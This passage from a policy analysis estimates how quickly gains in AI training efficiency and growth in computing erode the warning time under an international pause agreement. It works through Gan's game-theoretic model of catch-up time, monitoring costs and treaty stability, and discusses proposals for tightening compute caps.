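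Other evidence suggests a slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Their runs used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations, so the study would miss improvements that appear only in large runs. It would also miss anything that companies kept secret.

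After two years, the 100-day run would take 28 days at Patel and Han's rate, 11 days at threefold a year and under three days at sixfold. At 60-fold it would take 40 minutes, which seems implausible as a forecast. An average rate can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computing 7.2-fold on its own. A similar jump would cut the 100-day run to 14 days with little warning.

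Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of the evaluation group METR estimate that improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss has sped up about sevenfold since February 2026. Their comparison covers 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. This figure can't simply replace the threefold rate, because loss depends on the amount of computing as well as on how efficiently developers use it.

A rough calculation suggests that the earlier period was unusually slow. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI*. With threefold gains in efficiency, that is equivalent to 12 times as much computing each year. Suppose that every twelvefold increase lowers the loss by about the same amount. If OpenAI had kept up that pace before February, a sevenfold faster fall since then would require 12<sup>7</sup>, or about 36 million, times as much computing each year, which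 is impossible. More probably, OpenAI's pretraining had barely advanced before February. Mowshowitz notes that the data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

This fits gw's explanation that two years of accumulated research arrived at once. That explanation is less alarming about the long-run rate of progress, but it is worrying for a pause. An owner who broke an agreement after two years would similarly have a large campus and new methods that nobody had been allowed to use at full scale. Forethought raises a similar problem with Plan A, under which companies would publish new algorithms and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A violator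 could immediately start using all the banned algorithms.

### Gan's agreement clock

Efficiency shortens the warning, but growth in computing power can too. In Gan's model, that growth shortens the warning even if both countries keep every promise.

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop making their models more capable, continue their safety research and go on adding chips. If the follower then starts advancing in secret, it makes progress through its own research and by absorbing what the leader has already worked out. The absorbed part closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it fades as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research moves at a constant speed *a*, the gap is *G*, and absorption closes a share *δ* of it each month, the time to catch up is

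*T* = (1/*δ*) · ln(1 + *δG*/*a*).

This period is longer than the six-month lag. Gan sets the numbers so that the period is 12 months at the start of the pause, with absorption providing 81% of the follower's initial progress.

In the full version, *a* grows. Computing power doubles every six months, and Gan assumes that quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The two countries' models stand still during the pause, so comparing them alone would show no change, but a secret project that starts later has more chips to work with. It would take 8.61 months to catch up if it started after one year of the pause, and 5.74 months if it started after two.

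The response window is the catch-up time minus the time that the leader needs to restart, which is zero in the main example. Gan then asks how much monitoring it takes to make cheating unattractive. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the two end up in an open race. If inspectors would uncover a secret project at an average rate of *m* times a month, they catch it within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. A country that gets caught ends up in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

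*m* · *w* ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. So *m* can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.056, and the window must be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

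| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower does as much safety research as the leader, under inspection | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing as the leader | Never supportable |

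The calibration is illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and took the 12-month catch-up time from an AI Futures Project scenario. Gan describes the dates as conditional on those inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The model also treats falling behind as a decisive loss. Yet in the example, a leader that waited out the planned 36 months would lose its lead but still reach the most advanced level first after restarting on schedule.

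Gan's minimum level of monitoring is enough to deter cheating, but it would give inspectors only a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time. A government that wanted a 90% chance would need *m* to be 0.19 at the start of the pause, more than three times the level either country would pay for.

The warning shrinks only because total computing grows. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up after two years. A facility cap doesn't keep the stock from growing, because it allows any number of smaller sites. This growth also makes destroying chips less effective. Half of Abilene's capacity is now about 1.4% of the American total. If the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, that same capacity will be 0.13% of it in two years, and a government could refill the campus with chips from its other sites with hardly any disruption.

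### Should computing power keep growing?

Forethought's criticism of Plan A describes a much larger version of the same problem. According to the plan's supplement, total computing power rises about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly from 2034. Forethought rounds this to a hundredfold increase by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's rule, ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5<sup>2</sup> = 25 times faster than without the extra computing power. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be 5<sup>4</sup>, or about 600, times faster, and a process that would have taken a year would take less than a day.

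Both figures extend one rough rule across a ten-thousandfold increase, so the 600 in particular deserves little trust. Forethought's other point holds whatever the exact speed is. As computing accumulates, more companies and countries have enough of it to start an explosion themselves, which gives each a reason to go first for fear that another will. How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Making an uncontrolled explosion faster does little extra harm if it is almost certain to end in disaster anyway, but the accumulated chips could create the danger if a lack of computing would otherwise have prevented an explosion.

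The case for letting computing grow is that developers could make models more capable by making them larger, which Forethought thinks is probably safer than improving the software. A very large model can reason in text that people can read, while a smaller one might need to reason in internal numbers that people can't read. Chips are also harder to steal than ideas, so progress in hardware is less likely to leak to secret projects.

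The alternative is to ban new chip factories and data centers and let software improve slowly. This leaves less computing power available if the deal fails. It is also easier to reverse, since governments could later allow more chips, whereas reversing a period of growth would mean destroying enormously valuable ones. Forethought leans towards starting with the ban for this reason, though it isn't sure which approach is safer.

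A facility cap alone restricts neither the number of chips nor improvements in software. Freezing the number of chips would stop Gan's clock, but the forbidden run would still get shorter if software kept improving. Scher and colleagues would restrict both, because AI could otherwise keep advancing through whichever one was left unrestricted.

### Can an agreement slow the gains?

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general AI more capable. Barnett expects any restraint lasting more than a few months to require some restrictions on research, and considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Both point out that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, so inspectors could interview them and might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project. Such checks would be much less useful if AI systems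 could do the research themselves.

A limit on training might slow the research by itself, because many improvements help only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves almost nothing at 10<sup>20</sup> operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. Developers who couldn't do large runs would have trouble finding or testing such methods. But a tenth of Abilene can perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in one to three days, so a cap on the site alone would hardly hinder them. And if Patel and Han are right that most of the gains come from data, the ban would also have to cover cleaning and selecting text, much of which looks like ordinary work.

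Lost skills and ageing equipment would lengthen breakout a little. Engineers who haven't managed a full-scale run for years would probably make mistakes, and some of the hardware would fail. If this made restoration in the main example take 90 days instead of 60, breakout after two years of threefold gains would take 38 days instead of 32. North Korea restarted its long-idle reactor in about five months, which is a reason not to count on a much longer delay.

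### A cap that tightens

If the computing needed for training falls threefold a year, an obvious remedy is to lower the cap at the same rate. An owner who could keep a tenth of the campus at signing could keep a thirtieth after one year and a ninetieth after two. Training within the cap would always take 1,000 days, so training without breaking the agreement would remain impractical.

Tightening the cap would hardly lengthen breakout if the removed chips were stored on site, because the owner would put them all back. With crews working at the same pace, breakout would take 64 days instead of 60 after one year, and 38 instead of 32 after two. Tightening adds much more time if the removed chips are destroyed and the owner can't get others, in which case breakout also stays at 1,000 days. A tightening cap therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the total number of chips.

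The cap also can't keep tightening forever. A tenth of Abilene is about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing that by three each year would lower the cap to 16, the draft's limit for chips outside monitored facilities, in about eight years. With sixfold annual gains, it would take about five. Below that limit, governments would be regulating equipment that small businesses own.

The burden on the owner might be lighter than it sounds. Scher and Thiergart note that better methods also make it cheaper to serve customers. A smaller campus might therefore do the same work. But every reduction gives the owner another chance to make excuses for delay, which was also a weakness of the limit on Iran's uranium stockpile. Drafters would also have to guess the rate in advance or agree on it each year. The draft allows its thresholds to be changed after it takes effect, which helps with sudden jumps if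 governments can agree quickly.

Pachocki's proposed limits on loss would avoid some of this, since a limit on how good a model may be doesn't need to be lowered as training gets more efficient. As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to go on. Governments would still need a separate way to stop anyone who ignored the limit, and they would have less and less time to do it.

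Drafters could instead tighten the monitoring. Gan suggests a detection standard that gets stricter over time, or an earlier date for ending the pause. In the example, a rule that inspectors must find a violation within a year is strict enough on the first day. A year later, inspectors could find a secret project in its tenth month, satisfy the rule, and still be more than a month too late. The monitoring needed to deter cheating doubles by the end of the second year, so drafters would have to secure funding and access for it at the start, while both sides still think the agreement is worthwhile.
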